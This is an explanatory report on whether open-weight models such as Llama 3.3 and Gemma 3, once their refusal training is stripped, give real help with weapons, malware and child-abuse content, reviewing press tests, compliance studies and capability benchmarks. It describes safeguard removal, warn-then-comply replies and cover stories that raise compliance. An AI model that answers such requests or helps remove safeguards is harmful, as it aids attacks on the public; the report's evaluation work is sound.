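# Do modified open models that answer dangerous requests show real misuse capability?

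## The May 2026 tests and the terms needed to judge them

On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that altered versions of two language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3, answered dangerous requests that the original versions refuse. Anyone can download both models and run them without going through Meta or Google. The newspaper ran the tests with Alice, which sells safety testing for AI systems, and named three kinds of request: biological weapons, malware and child sexual exploitation.

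The Financial Times reported that it removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using software from a public code repository and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered Llama answered a question about a toxin, on a topic that the original refused to discuss. An altered Gemma 3 answered a question about a toxic chemical, produced code for stealing card details and wrote stories that described child sexual abuse. The software's developer claimed that models altered with it had been downloaded 13 million times. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, told the newspaper that a task that once required an informed and persistent person is now much easier for an average person.

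Members of the US House of Representatives had watched a similar demonstration a month earlier. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the broadcaster NPR, quotes Representative Andy Ogles on how people could use such software to "destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction". But a model that answers a question about a weapon is still a long way from a weapon, and to understand that gap, a reader needs to know what the testers altered.

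### Open weights and refusal training

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. The weights determine what text the model produces in reply to a given input. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning that their companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Access to the weights is enough to remove a model's safeguards. The press, including the Financial Times, often calls open-weight models open-source. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company F5 Labs, who object to that label for the Chinese models they studied because developers mostly do not disclose the training data.

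In the first stage of training, Llama 3.3 learned from more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a copy of Meta's technical description. Most of what a model can produce about chemistry or programming comes from this stage. Meta then trained the model further on examples of good replies and used people's judgements of its replies to make it more helpful and safer. Refusal training is the part of this later work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is imperfect even in models whose weights nobody has modified. WXXI News reports that some harmful requests get through, that clever phrasing can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and that users complain about models refusing innocent questions.

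Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but does not reliably erase the knowledge behind the answer. Someone who holds the weights can alter them to remove the refusals while keeping most of the model's other behaviour and abilities. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes these safeguards as a thin layer over a capable model and predicts that people will probably always be able to remove such a layer. The press calls the result "uncensored" or "abliterated". A plainer term is "modified model", meaning an open-weight model that someone has altered after release so that it no longer refuses. Its "residual capability" is whatever it can then do to help cause harm.

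Many accounts also loosely call these models "fine-tuned". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), for example, counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning means further training on selected data, but people can also alter weights directly, without training data. The method used affects how to interpret a test result. Further training can add knowledge that the original lacked, in which case a good answer is poor evidence of what the model released by Meta or Google can do. Direct alteration adds no knowledge and may damage the model. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that stripped models can show measurable losses in performance.

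The developer of a closed model can still step in after release. Every request passes through its servers, so it can watch for misuse, filter replies, close an account, correct the model or withdraw it. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, even offline, and the developer can't see how it is used. Whoever runs the model can switch off any filters that sit outside it. A corrected version protects only against people who choose to install it. The developer can't recall the model either, because other people already have copies and can pass them on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release of weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance for businesses that Help Net Security covers, describe safeguards run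 by the provider as "no longer universally enforceable" when others hold the weights.

Meta has some legal control over Llama 3.3. Its download page for the model, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, has a form for contact details and sets out a licence. The licence bars users from removing safety measures or creating malicious code, and they must delete the model if Meta terminates their licence. But it lets them modify and redistribute the model, so a copy can reach someone who never filled in the form. Meta would also have to find out about a breach on a private machine before acting on it.

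### What the published examples contain

The Financial Times published two weapons examples, one about a chemical and one about a toxin, and neither concerns an agent that spreads from person to person. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism. Treaties class toxins with biological weapons, but toxins cannot multiply or infect anyone. The toxin question asked for a measure of lethality, the sort of figure that toxicology references print, so a model can answer it by reproducing one number from its training text. Work with a transmissible pathogen would require much more, and the published examples provide no evidence about whether a model could help with it.

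The newspaper reported that the models responded, but it described no check by an expert, such as a toxicologist or a chemist, that the answers were correct. Nor did it report that anyone had run the code to see whether it worked. It also did not give the number of prompts or the share that the models answered, although Alice's own study, which Orr (2026) described in April in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, did count answers. A newspaper has good reason not to print the answers, but since readers cannot check them, it would have helped to know who did and against what.

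The Financial Times altered Llama 3.3 itself, so the history of that copy is reasonably clear, but the article does not state who altered Gemma 3, or how. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance explains why testing alone cannot fill such a gap: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If someone had trained the Gemma copy further on harmful material, its answers would reflect that material as well as Google's work.

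Both models were old by the standards of the field. Meta released Llama 3.3 on 6 December 2024 and Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025, more than seventeen and fourteen months before the report. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a running ranking of models by capability. Its entry *Llama 3.3 70B* ranks that model 176th of 247, down from 12th of 83 at release, and its entry *Gemma 3 27B* ranks the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 163rd of 242. Both will have ranked somewhat higher on the day of the report, because the ranking has added newer models since May. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, Epoch AI lists Llama 3.3 at 47 percent and the best model at 97 percent, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

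This offers little reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that the British government commissioned, finds that major open-weight releases have narrowed the gap with the leading closed models, and the Financial Times put the usual lag at six to twelve months. The software's developer also told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, the successor to Gemma 3, within 90 minutes of its release. The tests are weak evidence about the most capable open-weight models of 2026, but they give no reason to think that newer models resist the same treatment.

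The size of the models complicates the claim that anybody can do this. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that a person with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now run software that strips a model of its safeguards. Llama 3.3 is listed in only one size, 70 billion parameters, which takes about 140 gigabytes at the common two bytes per parameter, far more memory than a cheap laptop has. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* promotes Gemma 3 for its modest hardware needs, but Google's launch chart estimates that even the 27-billion-parameter version needs one H100, a data-centre processor. People can compress a model to fit a smaller machine or rent a larger one by the hour, and either might count as "without any specialist hardware". The newspaper did not describe the machine it used.

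Size matters because larger models tend to be more dangerous. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that among Llama 3 models, dangerous capabilities increase with model size once safeguards are removed. The modified models that anyone can run may therefore be different from the dangerous ones.

### The replies

Google did not dispute the result. It called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said its own open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta assesses the capabilities of its open models before release and, under its release framework, withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. GitHub, which hosts the software, said it prohibits content that directly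 supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It does not ban source code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, because it believes such code has educational value and, on balance, benefits the security community. Alice did not notify any of the three companies before sharing its findings with the newspaper.

Schwartz thought that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that society needs to prepare. He told NPR that people can use open models for "great things and terrible things", and he named pursuing criminals and researching computer security as legitimate uses for models without guardrails.

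He also has a product to sell. Alice traded as ActiveFence until January 2026, when Alice's *The "Secret Sauce" Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026) announced the new name and a range of testing and protection services. By August, Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at close to $100 million. Public worry about unsafe models is good for such a business. But Globes lists Google among the laboratories Alice helps, and Alice (2026) names Google and Meta among the platforms its technology protects, so the company had something to lose by embarrassing them. The commercial interest is a reason to ask for the full method and an independent repeat, but not to doubt that the models answered.

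Google and the person close to Meta both responded to a report about refusals by pointing to pre-release assessments. This implies a coherent defence, that a model someone has altered may answer any request and still pose a tolerable risk if its answers are not good enough to help anybody do something terrible. The newspaper's examples neither support nor refute this defence, because they concern whether the models answer, not how useful the answers are.

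### Four claims that the report can seem to prove

A reader may take four separate claims from the report, and each needs its own test. The claims are that modified models answer dangerous requests, that the answers are correct, that they add something to what people could already find, and that people use them to do harm.

It is easiest to establish whether a model answers. A tester gives the same harmful requests to the original and modified versions and calculates the share each one answers instead of refusing, called the compliance rate. The Financial Times examples show that modified versions of Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 answer at least some requests of each kind, but they are not enough to calculate a compliance rate.

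Correctness must be measured differently, by having experts check the output or by testing it. Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge, and the model may write fluently whether or not the content is true. *Guardrails Under Test* states that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". FAR.AI's toolkit therefore scores accuracy and compliance separately when it estimates the safety gap, the difference in effective dangerous capability between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. "Effective" here means that the model must both answer and be right.

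Within a day or so, retellings of the May report had turned a claim that the models answer into a claim that they answer well. The Financial Times wrote that Gemma "responded" to a question and "generated code", but *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*, on the news site Techstrong, described "explicit instructions" and "functional malware". The Financial Times reported no test of whether the code worked. In *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, Curry (2026) wrote that both models responded to prompts on creating a biological weapon, but none of the published examples shows this.

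Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Even a correct answer may provide no uplift, since a model could give exactly the right figure for the published toxin question and help the user no more than a reference book would. Uplift also feeds into the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds to what existing tools already allow. Measuring uplift requires comparing people or outputs with and without the model, and the May report describes no such comparison.

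*Guardrails Under Test* raises a serious objection to judging uplift one answer at a time. It argues that small contributions accumulate over a long conversation, in which a model may correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or treat a violent project as a serious one. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that the cheerful encouragement some modified models offer worries him more than the information. If they are right, comparing a model with a search engine only on the facts each provides will miss part of the effect. This supports running longer and better trials, but the fact that a model answered a request still does not measure uplift.

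Laboratory tests cannot establish actual harm. That evidence has to come from investigators, courts and researchers who follow criminal forums. Open-weight models run privately, which alarms people and also hides evidence of misuse. As a result, WXXI News could describe only anecdotal signs of how people use them, and a lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for a service that keeps logs. Even a confirmed case would not prove uplift, because the person might have been able to commit the crime just as well without the modified model.

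The stories of child sexual abuse fit this scheme badly. The text itself is the harm, so nobody needs to check its accuracy or ask whether it helped a reader complete some further task. An answer to such a request is therefore much stronger evidence of real misuse capability than an answer to a request about weapons or malware.

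## Measuring how often a modified model answers

A modified model's compliance rate doesn't by itself show how much the modification changed, because unmodified models also answer some harmful requests. A tester needs the original model's rate on the same requests as a control.

Two further controls make the result easier to trust. The first is to run the same test on a model already trained not to refuse. If that model seems to refuse often, either the test is faulty or the model still refuses despite its training. The second is to give the modified model harmless requests and check whether its replies are still sensible, because a clumsy modification can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing but also stops writing anything useful.

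### Choosing the prompts and the number of replies

The measured effect depends largely on the choice of prompts. Refusal training works best against requests that openly state a violent plan, so the original model rarely answers them and the altered model answers many more. Ambiguous requests produce a smaller rise because the original already answers many of them. Standard published prompt sets cause another problem, since people may have used them to alter the models being tested. Sokhansanj (2025) avoided those sets for this reason in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of modified models. He had a language model draft new prompts and then edited them himself.

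The number of replies collected for each request matters because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose a model answers a request one time in ten. A tester who asks once will probably record a refusal, but a user who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Testing with single replies therefore understates what a persistent user can get, mainly from the original model, because the modified one answers almost every time. This makes the modification look more important than it is. Switching the randomness off makes a test easier to repeat but hides the variation.

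### Deciding what counts as an answer

Many replies are hard to classify. A model may warn that a request is dangerous and then fulfil it. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), the full report on Alice's own test, found that models frequently did this. A grader who looks only for refusal phrases will wrongly count these replies as refusals. They should count as answers, since the user can ignore the warning.

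Vague replies, such as a few sentences on the topic that give no real guidance, are harder to classify. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, while Orr counted them as refusals. Either rule is defensible, but because they differ, readers cannot compare the two rates directly.

A model may also reply with a story. When the request concerns a weapon or malware, a grader should ignore the fiction and check whether the story contains the technical content. A story that describes child sexual abuse counts as an answer however it is framed.

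Modified models also sometimes produce nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. Sokhansanj found that 2.6 percent of the modified models' replies were nonsensical and another 0.6 percent were errors, and he counted both as non-compliance. That is reasonable because the user gets no answer, but it makes a broken model look like one that refuses, so it helps that he also reported these replies separately.

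Most researchers then use another language model to apply the rules to hundreds or thousands of replies. These graders vary a lot. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies himself and checked five AI graders against his labels. On the simple question of whether a model had complied, the labels from OpenAI's GPT-5 matched his 99.7 percent of the time, while those from Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times later altered, matched only 68.3 percent of the time. He was the only human labeller, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with him.

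The September 2025 preprint of Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported compliance rates of 18.8 percent for unmodified models and 74.1 percent for modified ones. Its grader was a model that later matched Sokhansanj's labels 89.0 percent of the time. The peer-reviewed version, published in October, used GPT-5 as the grader and reported 19.2 percent for unmodified models and 80.0 percent for modified ones. Both versions list the same models, so the new grader probably explains most of the six-point rise among the modified ones. The later figures are better, though people still quote the preprint's. In January, Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page notice on the article, which is worth checking before relying on the article's numbers.

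### Alice's test

Orr co-founded Alice and is its chief technology officer, so he shares the company's commercial interest in the result. He took five safety-trained models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and NVIDIA. He used the same software to alter them all, and gave each model 110 prompts before and after altering it. The prompts included 20 each on biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details) and violent extremism, and 10 on child exploitation.

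Before they were modified, the five models complied with 32 of 550 requests, or 5.8 percent. Afterwards they complied with 539, or 98.0 percent, and each model's compliance rate was between 96 and 100 percent. NVIDIA's model went from refusing every prompt to answering all of them.

The stated definition of compliance was strict. A reply counted only if the model "substantially provided what the prompt was seeking". For malware, that meant functional code, and for phishing, a ready-to-use web page. An AI grader classified the replies. Orr reports a manual audit but does not say how many grades it changed.

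But Orr also capped each reply at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Many working programs are longer than that, and the report does not describe anyone running the code. "Functional" therefore seems to mean that the code looked functional to the person or model that read it. Orr acknowledges as a limitation that he measured whether the models complied, not whether their output was correct or useful.

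Orr was less careful when he announced the results on Alice's website. He wrote that any teenager could download such a model and "immediately get detailed instructions" for making a drug or a bomb. That claim is about the quality of the answers, which he had not measured, and none of his six categories covers drugs. The compliance figures are plausible, because other researchers have found the same pattern, but the report is a better source for them than the announcement.

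The control was a version of Llama 3.1 that someone else had trained specifically to drop its safety restrictions, yet it refused 47 of the 110 prompts. After Orr altered it in the same way as the others, it complied with 107. An "uncensored" label is therefore poor evidence of how often a model answers, so testers need to measure that too.

The control also makes Orr's breakdown by category harder to interpret, because he added its replies to those of the five safety-trained models. Of the 95 answers he recorded before alteration, 63 came from the control and only 32 from the safety-trained models, across all six categories. A reader could easily take the 26.7 percent compliance with malware requests before alteration, for example, as the rate for the safety-trained models alone.

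### How precise the 98 percent is

If the 550 replies were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around Alice's result (roughly, the range of true rates that fits the data) would run from about 96.5 to 98.9 percent. But they are not independent, because Orr gave all five models the same 110 prompts. A prompt that confuses one model is more likely to confuse another, so five replies to one prompt provide less information than replies to five different prompts.

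A standard correction divides the number of replies by 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two models' results on the same prompt and 4 is the number of models minus one. If ρ is 0, all 550 replies count in full. If ρ is 1, the models always succeed or fail together, so the replies count as only 110 independent ones and the interval widens to about 93.3 to 99.4 percent. The right interval is between these extremes, and the report does not give the prompt-by-prompt results needed to estimate ρ. The failures do cluster by topic, though. Of the 14 replies that fell short across all six altered models, 13 were to prompts about violent extremism or child exploitation. Orr says that the models had misread these prompts or written a sanitised version, and he does not think that any refusal training was left.

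Even the wider interval doesn't account for several limits of the test. Orr wrote the prompts to be direct, and nobody knows how well they resemble what people with bad intentions type. He also used only one piece of software, with its default settings, and his largest model had 30 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama 3.3.

None of this changes the main finding, since a rise from 5.8 percent to anything above 90 is enormous, but it matters for ranking models. NVIDIA's altered model complied with all 110 prompts and Google's with 106, and a gap of four prompts is weak evidence that NVIDIA's is more willing. If the two models were equally willing and each of the four failures was equally likely to come from either one, all four would come from the same model one time in eight.

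### Why downloaded models answered less often

Sokhansanj tested models that other people had already modified and shared. He searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for words that suggest someone has removed a model's safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories with about 43 million recorded downloads. The repository count may overstate the number of models with safeguards removed. His search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed refusals, and many repositories hold compressed versions, so one modified model can appear several times. The download count may also exceed the number of users, because one person may download the same model repeatedly. He tested 20 of the models he found, along with five unmodified models.

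| | Orr | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|
| Who altered the models | The tester, with one piece of software | Various people, with various methods |
| Modified models tested | 5, plus the control | 20 |
| Prompts | 110, on weapons, malware, phishing, extremism and child exploitation | 50, mostly on matters that EU or Chinese rules cover |
| Partial answers | Count as refusals | Count as compliance |
| Longest reply | 512 tokens | Usually 5,000 tokens |
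| Compliance, unmodified | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| Compliance, modified | 98.0% | 80.0% |

The grading rules do not explain why Sokhansanj's modified models complied less often than Orr's. Sokhansanj graded partial answers more generously, so his 80 percent compliance rate would have been even lower under Orr's rule. He also counted nonsense and errors as non-compliance, but this lowered the rate by only about three points.

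The prompts explain some of it. About three quarters of them concern topics such as discriminatory hiring software, manipulative apps or posts that Chinese censors would remove, and none concerns a biological or chemical weapon. The modified models answered prompts about bias least often, and Sokhansanj suggests that people who alter models may not care much about that category. But for the prompts closest to Alice's, which are requests for harmful instructions, he reports only that compliance rose from about zero to more than 75 percent. That category contains just three general prompts, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the choice of topics is not the full explanation.

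The most likely remaining reason is the quality of the alterations. Orr altered his models himself and got nearly the same result every time, while Sokhansanj used whatever models were available, including some old ones and some compressed ones. Alice's control supports this explanation, since it was also somebody else's work and complied with only 57 percent of the prompts before Orr altered it again. The most compliant of Sokhansanj's 20 models answered nearly everything, while the versions of Llama were among the least compliant.

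That last model matters more than the average for judging misuse. Someone who picked a modified model at random would get answers 80 percent of the time on average, but a determined person can try another model if one refuses, or make their own, as the Financial Times did. The share of requests they could get answered is closer to Alice's 98 percent.

Sokhansanj's study also matches modified models with unmodified ones less closely than Alice's does. Only some of his 20 modified models were made from one of the five unmodified models he tested, so the gap between 19.2 and 80.0 percent partly reflects differences between models. One of these five unmodified models complied with 39 percent of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 percent.

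### Scoring willingness and help separately

Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, published pilot results in July 2026 from a benchmark that separately measures whether a model will answer and whether the answer would help someone carry out an attack. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, most of which had their safeguards intact. To score how much each reply would help, it ran equivalent web searches and compared the reply with what a competent person could have found.

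The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases, and only around a third of all replies gave real assistance beyond the search results. Roughly one reply in ten was neither a full refusal nor much help, and a plain compliance test might have counted many of those as dangerous. In 15 percent of replies, the model warned the user or began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway, and a careless test would have counted those as safe.

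Two of the 27 models were modified, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The pilot averaged about ninety replies per model, so these figures are less precise than Alice's, but they fit the same pattern.

In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism also found that the stated reason for a request strongly affects whether models that still have their safeguards comply. For the same requests, compliance was 17 percent when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. Most of the examples in Alice's report declare a violent purpose, which a real attacker need not do. Someone with a cover story could therefore probably get the same original models to comply much more often than the 5.8 percent Alice measured, so altering a model would probably gain that person less than the 92 percentage points in Alice's results.

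The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed, and it collected one reply to each prompt, with no follow-up. Its measure of help compares texts, so it does not show whether a person would have achieved more with the model than without it.

### What a high compliance rate establishes

There is now strong evidence that refusals do not survive deliberate modification. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made all 21 open-weight models they tested far more willing to answer harmful requests while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Another newspaper test with another pair of models would add very little to this evidence. Anyone assessing a new open-weight model should assume that users can remove its refusals, unless the developer can show otherwise.

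A high compliance rate is almost no evidence that a model's answers work. It also doesn't show which modified models are more dangerous, because nearly all of them can reach a high score. In Alice's test, a model with 8 billion parameters complied with 99.1 percent of requests and one with 24 billion complied with 98.2 percent. Sokhansanj also found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its compliance. But FAR.AI found that dangerous capabilities grow with size once the safeguards are gone, so two models with the same compliance rate may differ greatly in how much harm they could help someone do.

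A high compliance rate can be a sign of damage to the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that a modified model keep most of its abilities, some models scored as very harmful although they may have lost the skills needed to give practical help. Testers who report a compliance rate should therefore also report how both the modified model and the original score on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

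## Measuring whether the answers are correct and usable

A language model writes by choosing words that are likely to follow the ones before them. This usually produces true statements on subjects that its training text covers often and well, but the model writes in the same assured style about subjects that the text covers thinly. A laboratory procedure with one wrong quantity looks just like the correct procedure. The readers most likely to notice the error already know the right quantity, so they need the model least.

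An untrained grader can judge only surface features such as length, detail and technical vocabulary. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging the quality of a harmful answer takes considerable expertise. Using another language model as the grader doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then establish that the grader knows the subject. Alice's test had this weakness when an AI grader decided whether code was functional.

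In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics, got past the refusals in eight ways, and marked the replies against the answer key. The most damaging method reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent, while the least damaging barely reduced it. Only one of the methods changed the model's weights, so these figures can't be used to predict the loss in a modified model. However, they show that a model that has stopped refusing can give much worse answers than it could before.

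### FAR.AI's estimate of the safety gap

The most direct test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and compare its replies with answers written by experts. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the full paper on FAR.AI's software, knew of no such set of questions and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

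*effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a proxy benchmark × compliance rate*

A proxy benchmark uses harmless questions to test for knowledge that would also help someone cause harm. The safety gap is the modified model's score minus the released model's score.

FAR.AI measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has about 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is close to or is one component of something dangerous. Specialists wrote them, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive. As a result, anyone can run the test and publish the scores without handing out instructions.

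Harmless questions also have the advantage that models with their safeguards intact rarely refuse them. To handle the occasional refusal, FAR.AI's software compares how likely the model is to begin its reply with A, B, C or D and takes the most likely letter as the answer, even if the model would have refused. The score therefore reflects what the model knows and hardly depends on its willingness to answer.

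To measure compliance in biology, FAR.AI used 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. One language model wrote the questions and another judged whether each reply complied. The set has no reference answers, so it can measure only willingness. According to FAR.AI's shorter web summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the team instead picked out the more dangerous WMDP questions and reworded them. Anyone repeating the test should find out which account is right, because under the second one both halves of the estimate would cover the same topics.

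### Results for Llama 3

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 percent to about 85 percent. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests the models answered from typically under 5 percent to up to 95 percent.

The safety gap grew with model size. In the original models, effective dangerous capability mostly stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only those would have seen almost no difference between small and very large models. The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two families are too few to establish a general rule.

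Before modification, Llama 3.3 70B, the model that the Financial Times altered, complied with dangerous biology requests much more often than other Llama models. The unmodified model did refuse to discuss the topic of the newspaper's toxin question, but across many such questions the modification probably made less difference than it would have in another Llama model. The paper names Llama 3.3 70B, but the captions in FAR.AI's web summary name Llama 3.1 70B, so which version was tested needs checking.

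This exception also shows that a small safety gap doesn't mean a model is safe. The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, so a model that complies often from the start has a smaller gap than an equally knowledgeable model that refuses. A model released without any refusal training would have a gap of zero. A modified model's own score is a better measure of what a criminal could get from it.

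### A worked example

Suppose three modified models each comply with 95 percent of dangerous requests. The first gets 85 percent of the proxy questions right, like the largest Llama model, and the second gets 55 percent, like the smallest. The third gets 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing on questions with four options.

| Accuracy on the proxy | Accuracy × compliance | Accuracy corrected for guessing | Corrected accuracy × compliance |
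|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.81 | 80% | 0.76 |
| 55% | 0.52 | 40% | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0% | 0 |

The correction subtracts 0.25 from the accuracy and divides the result by 0.75. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. This is a simplification, since a model may rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

Without the correction, a model that knows nothing appears to have nearly a third of the dangerous capability of the best one. The smaller of the other two models seems to have almost two thirds of the larger one's capability before the correction and only half afterwards. A person who asks a model for help has no list of options to choose from, so the corrected figures are closer to what that person would get.

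Even the corrected figures measure knowledge of one fact at a time, while a practical task usually needs many. If a procedure depended on ten facts and a model had an 80 percent chance of knowing each, it would get all ten right about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 40 percent, it would do so about once in ten thousand attempts. These calculations are only illustrative, because errors tend to cluster and a user can look some facts up. Still, they suggest that the difference between small and large models matters more for a long task than the scores in the table imply.

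### Whether harmless questions predict dangerous answers

Multiplying a model's answer rate by its accuracy gives the share of dangerous requests it answers correctly, but only if certain assumptions hold. One is that the model is equally accurate on the requests it answers and those it refuses. This assumption hardly matters for a modified model. If the model answers 95 percent of requests and knows the answer to 85 percent, it must correctly answer between 80 and 85 percent of all requests, however the two groups overlap.

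The other assumption, that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, matters much more. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if models are less accurate on dangerous questions.

Li and colleagues could check this using 122 biology questions they had removed from WMDP for containing sensitive information. They tested two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and each scored similarly on the removed questions and the public ones. After the researchers used a training technique to remove much of the models' knowledge of the subject, both scores fell but remained similar.

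This is the best evidence here that the proxy works, but it comes from two models that are now old and small, and the withheld questions came from the same project and had the same format as the public ones. The check supports the claim that a model which knows the harmless facts probably knows the sensitive ones too. It did not test whether either model could write a procedure that somebody could follow.

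Li and colleagues concluded that a model with a low score on the WMDP benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They also concluded that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

High scores on WMDP are now normal, so testers can learn little from it about which current model would help an attacker most. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, reports biology scores of 78 to 86 percent for four open-weight models. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, scored about the same as the best of them.

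### What multiple choice leaves out

WMDP's biology questions mostly test recall. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that reasoning before answering raised Claude models' scores by only 1 percentage point on these questions, compared with 25 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Someone attempting a difficult task also needs a model that can explain why a step failed, notice that two instructions conflict, or adapt a method to the equipment they have.

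Multiple-choice questions can also fail to reveal damage to a model. Dombrowski and colleagues had the Llama models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words and used another AI model to rate the replies. Some ways of removing the safeguards lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while others had almost no effect. Accuracy on WMDP hardly changed in either case. A multiple-choice answer is only one letter, so a model that has become worse at writing full answers can still pick the right one.

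The formula has no term for this loss, so two modified copies of one model could both score 0.81 even if one writes noticeably worse answers. A tester can't correct for this by subtracting 10 to 30 points, because explaining a long technical procedure is quite different from answering trivia, and the loss could be larger or smaller. The safest course is to test the particular copy on tasks that require written answers.

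### Troubleshooting questions

Tests of laboratory troubleshooting come closer than WMDP to measuring practical help. Each question describes an experiment or a problem with one, and the model has to say what a skilled worker would conclude or do. Much of the knowledge needed comes from practice and is harder to find in textbooks than the facts that WMDP covers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, compares its open-weight model Beam with 12 others on several such tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. One test has 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. Another has 107 text questions about virology methods and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Blind guessing would succeed about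 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten, so luck affects these scores far less than it affects WMDP scores.

All 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent on the pathogen test, whereas the median human expert scored below 31 percent on questions chosen to match their own field. On the virology questions, experts scored 21 percent, Beam 52 and the best model 56. Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers, so modified versions of these models might score slightly higher if the modifications did not reduce their abilities.

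These results weaken the argument that open-weight models don't know enough to be dangerous, but they come from written questions, and nobody carried out an experiment. The experts also answered only a subset of the questions. A model can outscore specialists on such questions and still fail to make a beginner competent. In a small trial of two of these models, described in the same report, 17 of 20 people without a scientific education scored zero on a written laboratory plan, even though each had one of the models to help.

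### Written answers and expert rubrics

Open-ended questions test whether a model can produce an answer without options to choose from, but they are harder to grade. The usual solution is a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer must contain. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science tasks, each research question has a rubric worth 10 points. A grader can check each item and mark it as passed or failed, and the items cover steps in the reasoning as well as the final answer. An answer that earns at least 7 points counts as a success.

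A pass mark of this kind suits an exam better than a test of dangerous capability. An answer could earn 9 points out of 10 and still be useless because the missing point was for the step that everything else depended on. An answer could also earn only 4 points but supply the one thing an otherwise competent person lacked. A rubric for misuse should therefore identify the essential steps and report the results for them separately from the total score.

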